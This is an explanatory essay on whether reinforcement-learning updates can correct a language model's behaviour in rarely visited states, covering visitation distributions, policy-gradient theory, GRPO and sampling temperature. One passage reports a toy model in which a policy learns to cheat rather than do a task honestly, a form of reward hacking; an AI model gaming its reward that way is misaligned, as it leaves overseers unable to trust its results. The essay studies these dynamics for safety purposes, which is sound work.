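# Exploration Coverage in Reinforcement Learning: Can Gradient Updates Correct Rarely Visited States?

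## States, visits and updates in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring what it does, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Game-playing programs and robots learn this way, and since about 2022 developers have used it to finish the training of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. Only behaviour that occurs during training is scored, so anything the system could have done but didn't gets no direct correction.

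If a language model gave a dangerous answer once in a million attempts, a training run could easily miss it. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), a paper on teaching models to use tools, describes a run of 500 steps, with 256 prompts per step and five attempts at each prompt, for a total of 640,000 attempts. At that failure rate, the run would contain 0.64 dangerous answers on average, with a 53% chance of containing none. NVIDIA reports a larger run of more than 1.2 million attempts for the reinforcement learning of its Nemotron 3 Super model, and the step counts in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) imply roughly 5.3 million for DeepSeek's R1-Zero model. On average, the failure would occur about once in NVIDIA's run and about five times in DeepSeek's.

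Even a low failure rate produces many failures once people start using a model. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that consumer users sent 2,627 million messages a day in June 2025. If one in a million answers were dangerous, ChatGPT would give these users about 2,600 dangerous answers a day. The audience has since grown, and BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports the company's newer figure. The question is whether updates computed from a few hundred thousand or a few million samples can correct what a model does in situations that those samples rarely or never covered.

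### A corridor, then a language model

To illustrate the terms, suppose a robot starts in cell 1 of a corridor of seven cells. In each cell it can step forward or leave by a side door, which ends the run. Reaching cell 7 also ends the run and scores one point, while leaving early scores nothing. The cell where the robot stands is its *state*, stepping forward or leaving is its *action*, the point is the *reward*, and one complete run is a *trajectory*, or *rollout*. The *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. If the policy gives stepping forward a probability of 1/10 in every cell, the robot reaches cell 7 once in a million runs on average, because it must step forward six times in a row.

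From cell 6, this policy earns 0.1 points on average, because it steps forward one time in ten and stepping forward there always earns one point. An action's *advantage* is how much more it earns on average than the policy does from the same state. In cell 6, stepping forward has an advantage of 0.9 and leaving has an advantage of −0.1. In cell 1, stepping forward has an advantage of only 0.000009, because the robot must still take five more unlikely steps to earn the point. Stepping forward therefore has its largest advantage in cell 6, which the robot reaches once in 100,000 runs.

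The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps these terms onto a language model. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The action is the next token, a word or a piece of one, and the policy is the model. The reward usually arrives only at the end, for instance one point if the final answer is correct. When the model writes alone, adding the chosen token to the text gives the next state, so all the randomness lies in the model's choice of tokens. When the model is an agent that searches the web or runs programs, the state also includes tool outputs, whose contents the model does not choose.

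Many runs through the corridor pass through the same cell, but two text answers that differ in a single early word are in different states from then on. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows ten billion two-token openings, and training will produce almost no long prefix twice. A *rare state* is one that training samples seldom or never, so nearly every exact prefix is rare. In practice, the term is useful for kinds of prefix, such as conversations where a tool has returned corrupted data or where a user has spent an hour coaxing the model towards something it should refuse.

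A single token can matter a lot, as *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows. The paper compares a small *base model*, the model from which a reinforcement learning run starts, with the version trained on mathematics. On 120 competition problems, the base model got 10.0% of its attempts right and the trained model 19.3%. The trained model habitually begins with the word "Alright". Forcing the base model to begin with that word, then letting it write the rest unaided, raised its score to 13.2%, about a third of the whole gain. In a further test, the researchers inserted the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' top choices differed, roughly 4% of positions. This recovered about 90% of the gain (95% interval: 77% to 109%) and nearly doubled the length of the answers. In both tests, the base model was writing from different states without having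 been retrained.

### The visitation distribution

How often a policy, started from given prompts or start states, is in each state is its *visitation distribution*. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, writes it for a language model as

$$d^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s\}\right]$$

The visitation probability of state $s$ is the share of steps in a $T$-step trajectory spent in $s$, averaged over the prompts and the random choices of the policy $\pi$. Nobody can compute this exactly for a language model, so researchers estimate it from samples. *Coverage* of states is how much of this probability the training distribution puts on the states that matter.

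The visitation distribution changes whenever the policy changes. The robot's chance of reaching cell 7 is the product of six probabilities of stepping forward. If training raises each of them from 0.1 to 0.5, that chance goes from one in a million to one in 64, and at 0.9 it is 53%, although the corridor is the same. The base and trained models that Zhang and colleagues compared differ in a similar way. Sixteen answers to one problem had 15.6 distinct openings on average for the base model and 3.2 for the trained model. After training, prefixes that start with "Alright, I have this problem" were common, and most of the base model's old openings were rare. Training therefore keeps changing which states the policy can learn about, sometimes for the better and sometimes not.

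A behaviour can be rare for two reasons. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, ask first whether the policy reaches a given prefix at all, and then whether it gives the useful action enough probability once there. An agent that would handle a damaged database badly, but has never encountered one, has the first problem. An agent that very occasionally answers an everyday request with an insult has the second, and the robot in the corridor has both.

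### Where states come from

The states a policy visits depend on the prompts or start states, its own actions, and the environment with its tools. Each can differ between training and deployment.

The prompts used in training can differ from those a model receives after release. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA's technical report on its model, describes how the developers dropped prompts that the model already answered correctly every time and ordered the rest by difficulty. This is a sensible use of computing time, but the resulting mix differs from the questions users send. The report also covers training against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety rules. The developers produced these attacks against an early version of the model, whereas attackers after release work on the finished one.

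Even if test prompts perfectly matched deployment prompts, there would be far fewer of them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) distinguish this difference in scale from a shift in the prompts themselves. They note that test sets hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models handle billions a day. They also measured the probability that a given query produces a bad output, either by sampling the query repeatedly or by computing the probability directly. Many queries that looked safe had a small but non-zero probability of producing a bad output, and much of the risk often came from the few queries with the highest probabilities.

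This complicates the one-in-a-million model, because failures at that rate could occur at random on any prompt or every time on one prompt in a million. The 640,000 attempts in *Knowing When to Ask* covered only 128,000 prompts, with five attempts at each. A run of that size has a 47% chance of containing a failure of the first kind but only about a 12% chance of containing one of the second, because repeating a harmless prompt doesn't help find a harmful one.

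The policy's own actions differ between training and use for more ordinary reasons. Developers often sample more randomly in training than afterwards. *EchoRL* (2026), for example, used a sampling temperature, which controls that randomness, of 1.0 in training and 0.6 in evaluation. Answers can also be longer in use than in training. NVIDIA capped Nemotron 3 Super's answers at 49,000 tokens and later at 64,000 in its main stage of reinforcement learning. If a user lets the model write well past that limit, it will continue from prefixes longer than any it produced in that stage. Finally, people use the policy from the end of training, while most of the training samples came from earlier versions of it, and no setting removes this difference.

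The training environment also affects which states a model visits. For software engineering, NVIDIA's developers started each rollout in a container holding a real code repository, let the model work on it, and ran tests to decide the reward. They varied the tools and prompts to match the formats of several coding agents. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), which covers a later model, describes training with many different harnesses so that the model would not depend on how any one of them works. A harness is the program that passes a model's tool calls to the outside world and brings back the results. In some of the example conversations that Nemotron 3 Super learned from before reinforcement learning, another language model had made up the tools' outputs. Live websites and other people's files produce things that were not in any of these training setups.

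A state can also be rare because it combines several uncommon events. If an unusual request, an unusual reply and an unusual tool error each occur independently one time in a hundred, a state with all three occurs one time in a million.

### One training step

At every position a language model computes a number for each token in its vocabulary, the token's *logit*. A function called the softmax turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

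$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $\tau$ is the *sampling temperature*. Higher values make unlikely tokens more likely, and lower values concentrate probability on the most likely tokens. A *tail token* is one with very low probability in the current state. The softmax never gives a token zero probability, so any text is possible in principle unless the developer cuts off the tail. Because the probabilities sum to one, raising one token's probability must lower that of others.

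In its main stage of reinforcement learning, *Nemotron 3 Super* used 256 prompts per step and 16 answers per prompt, or 4,096 answers per update. The algorithm was a version of GRPO (group relative policy optimization), which compares each answer with the others to the same prompt. Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a maths problem, drawing each token at random from its own probabilities, and a checker gives 1 to the four that end in the right number and 0 to the other twelve. The average is 0.25, so each right answer has an estimated advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. (Standard GRPO also divides by the spread of the group's rewards; some variants don't.) The update then slightly changes the model's parameters to raise the probability of the tokens in the right answers, each in the state where it occurred, and lower the probability of those in the wrong ones. All tokens in an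 answer share its advantage, so the update also pushes up the probability of a silly remark in a correct solution. The updated model then writes the next batch.

This kind of training is *on-policy*, meaning it uses states that the current policy reaches. Supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates written examples, uses states from a fixed dataset. In practice, training is often only approximately on-policy. At NVIDIA, the machines that generate answers may run one version behind the machine that updates the model, and a long answer can contain tokens from more than one version. *AgenticRoboRL* (2026) trained a planner for robots in rounds, collecting 384 attempts with a fixed model and then updating it about 34 times before the next round, so every update after the first in each round used attempts by an older version of the model.

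In training, the robot planner made six attempts for each task and start state. If all six earned the same reward, whether they all failed or all succeeded, every advantage was zero and the group contributed nothing to the update. This happens in most group-based methods.

Theory describes updates using the *expected gradient*, but a computer calculates a *sampled gradient*. The expected gradient multiplies each trajectory's advantage by the direction that would make that trajectory more likely, then averages over every trajectory the policy could produce, weighted by probability. A dangerous answer with a one-in-a-million probability is therefore always included, with that weight. The sampled gradient uses only the trajectories actually drawn. With 4,096 answers per batch, about one batch in 245 would contain the dangerous answer, and that batch would give it far more weight than the expected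 gradient does. The other batches would provide no direct information about it. At least in the simplest methods, the sampled gradient averaged over infinitely many batches equals the expected gradient. But a run of 500 batches would include the dangerous answer only about twice on average, and a slightly unlucky run would not include it at all.

In *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) describe two ways training can indirectly lower the probability of an answer that is never sampled. Other answers can gain probability, which lowers this one's because the total must stay at one, or training can push down similar answers and the effect can carry over. Much of the dispute is about how strong these effects are.

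### Rare failures and rare successes

Rare visits to a state can pose two different problems. In the corridor as described, cell 7 holds a reward, and the task is to make a rare good behaviour common. If cell 7 instead held an open stairwell with a penalty of one point, the task would be to make a rare bad behaviour even rarer. The policy visits cell 7 equally seldom in both corridors, but training goes very differently.

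When a robot happens to find the reward, the update makes it more likely to step forward, so each success makes further successes easier to sample. Falling down the stairs has the opposite effect, so the next fall comes later. Updates from falls therefore become rarer, and they run out before the behaviour is gone. Zhao, Li and colleagues observe that undesirable answers from language models also get fewer and fewer direct updates as training makes them less common.

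Rare failures are also harder to notice than a model's inability to solve a maths problem, which a developer can usually see. A robot that falls once in a million runs has an average score of −0.000001, which no realistic test would distinguish from the score of a robot that never falls.

Rare good behaviour is hard to start reinforcing, because if every attempt at a prompt fails, there is no success to reinforce. Some methods filter out such prompts, including DAPO, which *Supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites. But a model can sometimes learn to solve them later in training. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open models, tracks *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a model trained on office-type work, the share of prompts that none of 32 attempts solved fell from 9.3% to 1.9% during training. Presumably practice on other prompts or an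 occasional lucky success helped. Part of the fall may come from a change in the mix of prompts, since the figures are calculated per batch and long attempts tend to land in later batches.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues offer a way to describe such gains. They set a probability threshold and ask whether training lifts a state-action pair above it, which they call expanding the policy's effective support, or only redistributes probability among pairs already above it. Which behaviour counts as "new" therefore depends on the threshold, and "new" means previously too rare to count on, not impossible.

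There are four main views of what gradient updates can do about rare states. The first is that updates correct a policy's behaviour less in states it visits less often, so its behaviour in a state it almost never reaches hardly changes. The second is that learning in common states also corrects behaviour in rare states that resemble them, because a neural network uses the same parameters in every state. The third is that errors can be corrected as the policy reaches them, because a policy that starts to drift into a new state also starts to produce the samples needed to fix its behaviour there. The fourth is that training has to change the prompts, the start states or the sampling method until rare states turn up often enough to learn from.

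## The view that updates fade as visits become rare

If a policy rarely enters a state, training rarely corrects what it does there. This relation is exact in the simplest mathematical model of reinforcement learning, which Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) analysed in detail in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*. Policy gradient methods, including GRPO, change a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. In the simplest version, the policy is a table with a separate logit for every action in every state, so an update in one state doesn't affect the others. A language model shares its parameters across states, which may weaken much of what follows, but the table isolates the effect of visits.

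### The gradient for one logit

For such a table, the gradient of the expected reward $V$ with respect to the logit $\theta_{s,a}$ of action $a$ in state $s$ is

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial \theta_{s,a}}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,d^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,A^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives less weight to later rewards, and $d^{\pi}(s)$ is a visitation distribution that also gives less weight to later visits. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the same for every logit, so it does not affect how states compare.

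The visitation probability $d^{\pi}(s)$ appears because changing a logit in state $s$ affects the reward only when the policy is in $s$. The remaining factors come from the softmax. Raising one logit slightly adds probability to its action in proportion to $\pi(a\mid s)$, and takes the same amount from all the actions in proportion to their own probabilities. If $Q(s,a)$ is the average reward that follows action $a$ in state $s$, the policy's average reward in $s$ changes at the rate

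$$\pi(a\mid s)\Big[Q(s,a)-\sum_b \pi(b\mid s)\,Q(s,b)\Big]$$

The sum is what the policy earns on average from $s$, so the bracket is the advantage $A^{\pi}(s,a)$.

The product $d^{\pi}(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)$ is how often the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. How fast a logit changes therefore depends on how often the policy takes that action in that state and how much better or worse than average the action is.

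In the corridor, the robot reaches cell 6 once in 100,000 runs and steps forward there one time in ten, with an advantage of 0.9. The product of these three numbers is 0.0000009. The robot visits cell 1 on every run, but stepping forward there has an advantage of 0.000009, so the product is the same. It is also the same for every cell in between. Stepping forward has almost no advantage in the cells the robot visits often, and the robot rarely reaches the cell where the advantage is large.

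### How slowly a failure disappears

Suppose that in some state the policy can take a bad action, which earns 0, or a good one, which earns 1. If the bad action has probability $p$, the policy earns $1-p$ on average, so the bad action has an advantage of $-(1-p)$ and the good action an advantage of $p$. The two logits then have gradients of $-d\,p(1-p)$ and $+d\,p(1-p)$, leaving out the constant. With a step size $\eta$ that absorbs the constant, each update widens the gap between the logits by

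$$2\,\eta\, d\, p(1-p)$$

The learner in this example has perfect information. It computes the exact gradient at every step and never has to draw a sample.

Let $z$ be the gap between the logits, so that $p=1/(1+e^{z})$. If the steps are small, starting from equal probabilities, the number of steps needed to reach a gap of $z$ is about $(z+\sinh z)/(\eta d)$. A failure probability of 0.01 corresponds to $z=4.6$, which gives about $54/(\eta d)$ steps. With $\eta=1$:

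| Failure probability reached, from 0.5 | Steps if d = 0.1 | Steps if d = 0.001 | Steps if d = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66 | 6,600 | 6.6 million |
| 0.01 | 540 | 54,000 | 54 million |
| 0.001 | 5,100 | 510,000 | 510 million |
| 0.0001 | 50,000 | 5 million | 5 billion |

The ratios between columns are the same for any $\eta$, so a state that the policy visits 100,000 times less often always needs 100,000 times as many steps. The absolute numbers depend on $\eta$ and don't carry over to a real training run.

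The rows are just as discouraging. Once $p$ is small, it falls only like

$$p\approx\frac{1}{2\,\eta\, d\, t}$$

where $t$ is the number of steps so far. Halving $p$ takes a doubling of $t$, so each further halving takes as long as all the training before it. This happens even in common states, because the factor $\pi(a\mid s)$ shrinks as the failure does.

In one respect this is sensible behaviour. Multiplying $p$ by $d$ gives the state's contribution to the overall failure rate, about $1/(2\eta t)$, and $d$ has dropped out. After enough training, a state that the policy visits constantly and one that it visits rarely cause equally many failures per rollout. If deployment were exactly like training, nobody would have reason to complain about the rare state in particular, unless failures there were worse than elsewhere. (A larger penalty does help. If the bad action costs ten points rather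 than one, its eventual probability is ten times lower.)

The complaint becomes serious when state frequencies in deployment differ from those in training. If a state has probability $D(s)$ in deployment and had probability $d(s)$ in training, its contribution to failures in deployment is about $D(s)/(2\eta\, d(s)\,t)$. A state that is a thousand times more common in deployment than in training contributes a thousand times as many failures as one equally common in both.

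Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of On-Policy Policy Gradient Methods Under Distribution Mismatch*, proved a result of this kind for a narrower mismatch. In theory, each visit should be weighted by the discount factor, but many implementations skip the weighting and draw states uniformly from the stored rollouts. For a table of logits with one best action per state, they showed that the policy still converges to the optimal policy, with an error that shrinks like a constant divided by $t$. The constant contains a sum over all states of the required visitation probability divided by the sampled one, so a few states with very large ratios can dominate the error.

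The same formula also allows the mismatch to help, and it did in some of Wang and colleagues' experiments. On small grid tasks and a swinging-arm task, neural networks trained without the weighting sometimes learned faster than those trained with it. This offers little reassurance about rare states, though, because the analysis assumes that every state that matters has some chance of being a starting state, so none of them depends on the policy's choices to be visited.

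Their convergence proof uses a condition from earlier work by Laroche and Tachet des Combes that each state's visitation probabilities must sum to infinity over training. Training can violate this condition or come close to violating it, because an improving policy stops visiting the states that follow its mistakes. Suppose a mistake costs one point and leads to a second state, where failing to recover costs another point, and both errors start with a probability of 0.5. With a tabular policy, by the time training has reduced the probability of the mistake to one in a million, the probability of failing to recover has fallen only to about 11%, regardless of the step size or how common the first state is.

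### The mismatch coefficient

Theorists summarise such differences with the *distribution mismatch coefficient*, the largest ratio, over all states, of how often a target policy (usually the best policy) visits a state to how often the training distribution does. Xiao (2022), in *On the Convergence Rates of Policy Gradient Methods*, notes that the coefficient is infinite if the target policy visits any state to which the training distribution gives no probability. If training is spread evenly over all states, the coefficient is at most the number of states. For a language model, even this bound is too large to be reassuring because there are so many possible prefixes.

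Agarwal and colleagues used the coefficient in a *gradient domination* lemma, which turns a small gradient into a guarantee of good performance. It concerns the gradient with respect to the action probabilities themselves, not the logits:

$$V^{\star}(\rho)-V^{\pi}(\rho)\;\le\;\left\|\frac{d^{\pi^{\star}}_{\rho}}{d^{\pi}_{\mu}}\right\|_{\infty}\;\max_{\bar\pi}\,(\bar\pi-\pi)^{\top}\nabla_{\pi}V^{\pi}(\mu)$$

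The left side measures how far the policy $\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^{\star}$ from the start states $\rho$ that matter. On the right, the first factor is the mismatch coefficient, in which $\mu$ is the distribution of start states in training. The second factor is the largest improvement that the gradient predicts from moving towards any other policy.

The proof starts from the fact that the shortfall equals the advantages of the best policy's actions, averaged over the states that policy visits. Replacing each action with the one that has the highest advantage cannot lower this average. Multiplying and dividing by the training policy's visitation probability then turns it into an average over the states that training visits, with each state weighted by the ratio of the best policy's visitation probability to the training policy's. The largest ratio is an upper bound on all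 of them.

If the coefficient is 2, a policy whose gradient is almost zero must be almost optimal, but if the coefficient is a billion, the same gradient guarantees very little about how close the policy is to optimal. Agarwal and colleagues' guarantee for the simplest method they analysed requires a number of steps that grows with the square of the coefficient. Xiao improved other parts of that guarantee but not its dependence on the square.

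These are upper bounds, which could simply be pessimistic. To find out whether some dependence on coverage is unavoidable, Agarwal and colleagues constructed a chain of $H+2$ states with a reward only at the far end. Each state offers four actions, of which one leads towards the reward. Suppose the policy gives that action a probability below 1/4 everywhere, though never zero. When $H$ is large enough (above about 560), the gradient is at most $(1/3)^{H/4}$, while the policy falls short of the best one by at least

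$$\frac{H+1}{8}-\frac{(H+1)^2}{3^{H}}$$

For $H=600$, the gradient is smaller than $10^{-71}$ and the shortfall is at least 75 points of discounted reward. Many of the higher derivatives are exponentially small too, so a method that uses the curvature of the reward does not help. The mismatch coefficient in the chain grows at least as fast as $4^{H}$.

A small gradient can therefore mean either that the policy is good or that it never visits the states that matter. With logits, the extra factor $\pi(a\mid s)$ also makes the gradient small whenever the better action is unlikely, even in a state that the policy visits constantly.

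The chain is hard for policy gradients in particular. Agarwal and colleagues point out that algorithms designed to explore can solve it with a number of samples that grows only polynomially with its length. They also proved that gradient ascent on logits eventually finds the best policy if every state has some probability of being a starting state. They left open what happens otherwise, but worried that a low probability of visiting a state acts as a low learning rate for that state, which is the original form of this view. Even when convergence is guaranteed, it can take a very long time. Xiao notes that the faster convergence rates later papers proved for logits come with constants that can be enormous.

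### What a finite sample leaves out

So far we have assumed that the learner knows the exact gradient, but in practice it has only the rollouts it samples. If each rollout has probability $q$ of containing a particular failure, the chance that $N$ independent rollouts contain none is $(1-q)^N$, or roughly $e^{-qN}$. A developer needs about $3/q$ rollouts to have a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

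Training runs have grown quickly, which makes them more likely to sample rare failures, but they can still miss the rarest ones. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes more than 100 million rollouts over four weeks, about twenty times the estimate for DeepSeek's R1-Zero. If a failure kept a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in each rollout throughout training, a run of that size would almost certainly include it, with about 100 examples expected. At one in a billion, the failure would still have a 90% chance of never appearing.

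Sampling a failure is also not quite enough to correct it, because GRPO provides no learning signal when every answer in a group gets the same reward. If a model fails on a prompt 1% of the time, 85% of groups of 16 answers will have identical rewards, and at a failure rate of 0.1%, 98% will. If the model always fails on a prompt, GRPO provides no correction there.

One reason to accept this comes from a comparison with PPO (proximal policy optimization), an older method that does learn from such groups. The comparison, cited by Yang, Luo and colleagues (2025) in *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs*, traced PPO's instability to prompts so hard that every answer was wrong.

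Standard GRPO partly compensates for rarity by dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. A single failure among 16 answers has an advantage of −0.94 before the division and about −3.9 after it, so it counts roughly four times as much. This speeds up the correction by a constant factor, but a failure still has to appear among the answers to count.

Sampling also makes the speed of learning depend on luck. The research group Geodesic's blog post *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* simulates a policy that can either do a task honestly, which works 80% of the time, or cheat, which always earns the reward. Under the exact gradient, a policy that starts with very little cheating learns the honest method first and drifts towards cheating only after much more training. Under sampled updates, some runs from the same start happen to try cheating early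 and learn it straight away. Geodesic warns that a toy model doesn't prove anything about language models, but this one illustrates that rarity delays learning a behaviour the reward favours without preventing it.

### When rewards barely vary

The chain result might seem remote from language models, and Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, say as much. They treat a whole answer as a single action, so there is no long chain to walk down, and the prompt is the only state. But they found another way for the gradient to vanish. For a prompt $x$, they proved that

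$$\|\nabla V(x)\|\;\le\;6\,L\,J\,\sigma^{2/3}$$

where $L$ is the length of the answer, $J$ limits how strongly the model's logits respond to a change in its parameters, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the reward over the model's own answers to $x$. If nearly all of the answers earn the same reward, the expected gradient is close to zero, whether that reward is high or low.

With rewards of 0 and 1, a model that fails once in a million attempts and one that succeeds once in a million have the same reward standard deviation, 0.001, so the bound is the same for both. The bound is also loose in such cases. In the two-action example, the gradient shrinks in proportion to the failure probability, whereas the bound shrinks only in proportion to the cube root of that probability.

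Razin and colleagues then looked for the effect in practice, using the small models GPT-2 and T5-base on a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets. Three of the datasets had many prompts with low, nearly constant rewards. On NarrativeQA, which asks questions about stories, the correlation between a prompt's initial reward spread and how much its average reward changed was 0.48 under reinforcement learning and 0.05 under supervised fine-tuning. On IMDB film reviews, where low spread mostly meant the model was already doing well, both correlations were 0.72.

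Such correlations could simply reflect poor sampling, so the researchers removed sampling. They used classification tasks with few enough labels to compute the expected gradient exactly, and trained each model to spread its probability over several labels per example. For some examples, they then rewarded only a label outside that set. Reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward on those examples in a reasonable time, even with perfect information about every label. Supervised fine-tuning on the same labels succeeded quickly.

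In a simplified linear model, they proved that reinforcement learning needs a number of steps proportional to at least $1/\sigma^2$, while supervised fine-tuning needs at most about $\ln(1/\sigma)$. For $\sigma=0.001$, ignoring constants, that is a million steps for reinforcement learning and about seven for fine-tuning. The linear model and the old networks are very different from current systems, but the classification experiments are hard to dismiss because they show slow learning in a setting where nothing was left to explore.

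Raising the learning rate didn't help on NarrativeQA. The default setting reached an average training reward of 0.10, while the best of three higher rates reached 0.05. A higher rate scales up the contributions of all prompts together, so those of the flat prompts remain negligible compared with the rest. Adam, the standard optimiser, doesn't correct this either, because it rescales the combined gradient of a batch. A round of supervised fine-tuning beforehand did help, raising the final reward to 0.54. For a rare failure, this amounts to showing the model the right behaviour instead of waiting for it to sample the wrong one, which requires knowing where the failure is.

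### Large updates from unlikely tokens

One reply to this view is that unlikely tokens strongly affect training when they appear. Yang and colleagues proved that the size of the gradient from a single sampled token lies between two limits, both proportional to $1-\pi$, where $\pi$ is the token's probability. With equal advantages, a token with a probability of 1% can therefore produce an update about 100 times as large as one with a probability of 99%.

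Yang and colleagues checked this on a 7-billion-parameter model learning logic puzzles. When they updated the model using only tokens with a probability below 0.25, the overall pattern of changes closely resembled a full update's. This update left out the tokens the model was nearly sure of, yet those tokens shifted more than when the researchers trained on them alone. They regard the strong influence of unlikely tokens as a problem because it overwhelms finer adjustments. Among tokens with a probability above 0.75 that should have become more likely, slightly fewer than half did. Reducing the influence of unlikely tokens improved a smaller model's results on the puzzles by up to 46%.

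*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) argues that low-probability tokens receive much weaker updates than likely ones. This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, but they measured the update after a token has been drawn, while the paper's argument also includes how rarely the token is drawn. For a bad action of probability $p$, the update each time it is drawn is proportional to $1-p$, and it is drawn on a share $p$ of visits, so the average update per visit is proportional to $p(1-p)$. As $p$ falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, the update per draw hardly changes, but the average falls about ten-thousandfold. Large updates therefore help correct a failure once training has sampled it, without making training more likely to sample it.

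Even then, many training setups limit the effect of a single appearance. When developers reuse a batch of answers for several updates, GRPO and PPO track how far each token's probability has moved since the batch was drawn, and ignore a token once its probability has moved too far in the intended direction. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) shows that this *clipping* affects unlikely tokens most, because their probabilities change most in relative terms. Unlikely tokens dominate training when there are few updates per batch, as Yang and colleagues found, but with many updates, clipping removes so many of them that likely tokens dominate instead. The paper confirmed this reversal on a 7-billion-parameter model learning mathematics.

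Suppose the limit is a 20% reduction per batch. Without help from updates on other tokens, reducing a failure's probability from one in a hundred to one in a million would take roughly 41 batches that contain it, though overshooting could change that number. With 4,096 answers per batch, these batches come quickly at first, but by the end only one batch in 245 contains the failure.

### Removing the visitation factor

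The other reply goes to the formula itself. The *natural policy gradient* measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy's behaviour, not by how much it changes the parameters. Technically, it multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix called the Fisher information, which averages the policy's sensitivity to each parameter over the states it visits. In a table, the entries for a rarely visited state are small in proportion to $d(s)$. Inverting the matrix therefore cancels the $d(s)$ in the gradient, and the update becomes

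$$\theta_{s,a}\;\leftarrow\;\theta_{s,a}+\frac{\eta}{1-\gamma}\,A^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The action's own probability also drops out of the update. In the two-action example, with the constant again absorbed and $\eta=1$, the gap between the logits grows by 1 at every step. The failure probability drops below 0.01 after 5 steps and below one in a million after 14, regardless of how often the policy visits the state. The ordinary gradient needed 54 million steps to get below 0.01 in the rarest state of the table. Agarwal and colleagues proved that with exact advantages this method comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy in at most $2/((1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon)$ steps, a bound that has no mismatch coefficient and doesn't depend on the number of states.

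The fading is specific to the ordinary gradient, and the natural gradient removes it when the advantages are exact. This limits the view, but exact advantages require knowing how good each action is in every state, including states the policy has never entered. In practice, a learner has to estimate the advantages from rollouts, which amounts to fitting a regression on the states it visited. The regression has no data for an unvisited state, and in a table it can't generalize from other states. For a state visited once, the method makes a full-sized change based on a single, possibly unlucky outcome.

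The mathematical results reflect this. When Agarwal and colleagues allowed for estimation error, their guarantee multiplied that error by a number comparing the training data with the states the target policy visits. In the tabular case, that number is again a mismatch coefficient. It can be much smaller when states share features, which is the starting point of the argument for shared parameters. Xiao's bound on the number of samples for a related group of methods, with growing step sizes, contains the cube of the mismatch coefficient. Xiao also assumes a simulator that can start from any state. A developer with such a simulator for every situation a language model might meet would have much less of a problem with rare states.

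### Small expected pressure and missing information

There are therefore two obstacles, and either can occur without the other. First, the expected update is small even for a learner with complete information. Razin and colleagues' classification experiments isolate this obstacle, since they computed the gradient over every label and still saw almost no progress. Second, the learner has no evidence about a state it hasn't sampled. The natural policy gradient isolates this obstacle because it weights updates equally across all states but has no information about which direction to update the unsampled ones.

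A remedy for one obstacle may not remove the other. More training steps or a better update direction can strengthen the correction, but they can't reveal that an answer nobody has sampled is dangerous. If a user reports a dangerous answer, the developer knows what is wrong, but further training on the old mix of prompts would correct that answer as weakly as before. For the report to make much difference to the updates, the developer would have to start rollouts from the reported conversation, or sample such cases more often and reweight them.

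## How sampling temperature leaves trajectories untrained

When training seldom samples a failure, developers can raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more likely at every step. The policy then visits more unusual prefixes, but there are so many that it still almost never visits any particular one.

### One likely token and a thousand unlikely ones

Suppose that at temperature 1 a model gives one token a probability of 0.99 and each of 1,000 tail tokens a probability of 0.00001. Dividing the logits by a temperature $\tau$ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescaling the results so that they sum to one:

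$$p_i(\tau)=\frac{p_i^{1/\tau}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/\tau}}$$

At temperature 1, the top token is 99,000 times as likely as any one tail token. At 0.6 that ratio rises to about 212 million, and at 1.5 it falls to about 2,140. With 1,000 tail tokens, the chance of drawing one of them at 1.5 is 1,000/(1,000 + 2,140), or 32%.

Each time the policy draws a tail token, it departs from its most likely path. If every step had these same probabilities, answers of 1,000 tokens would look like this:

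| Temperature | Chance of a tail token per step | Average departures per answer | Answers with no departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.000005 | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| 0.8 | 0.0006 | 0.6 | 57% |
| 1.0 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 1.2 | 0.06 | 64 | almost none |
| 1.5 | 0.32 | 320 | almost none |

A real model is nearly certain at some positions and undecided at others, and one unlikely token can make it less certain about the next. The numbers would therefore differ, but a moderate change in temperature can still shift the frequency of very unlikely tokens by several orders of magnitude.

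### Why a higher temperature still misses particular prefixes

Each departure can go to any of 1,000 tokens, so $k$ departures at fixed positions allow $1{,}000^k$ choices of tokens, and varying the positions allows more. At temperature 1.5, the policy departs about three times in its first ten tokens, which allows a billion choices even at fixed positions. If 100 million rollouts of one prompt all departed three times at the same positions, they would cover at most a tenth of these.

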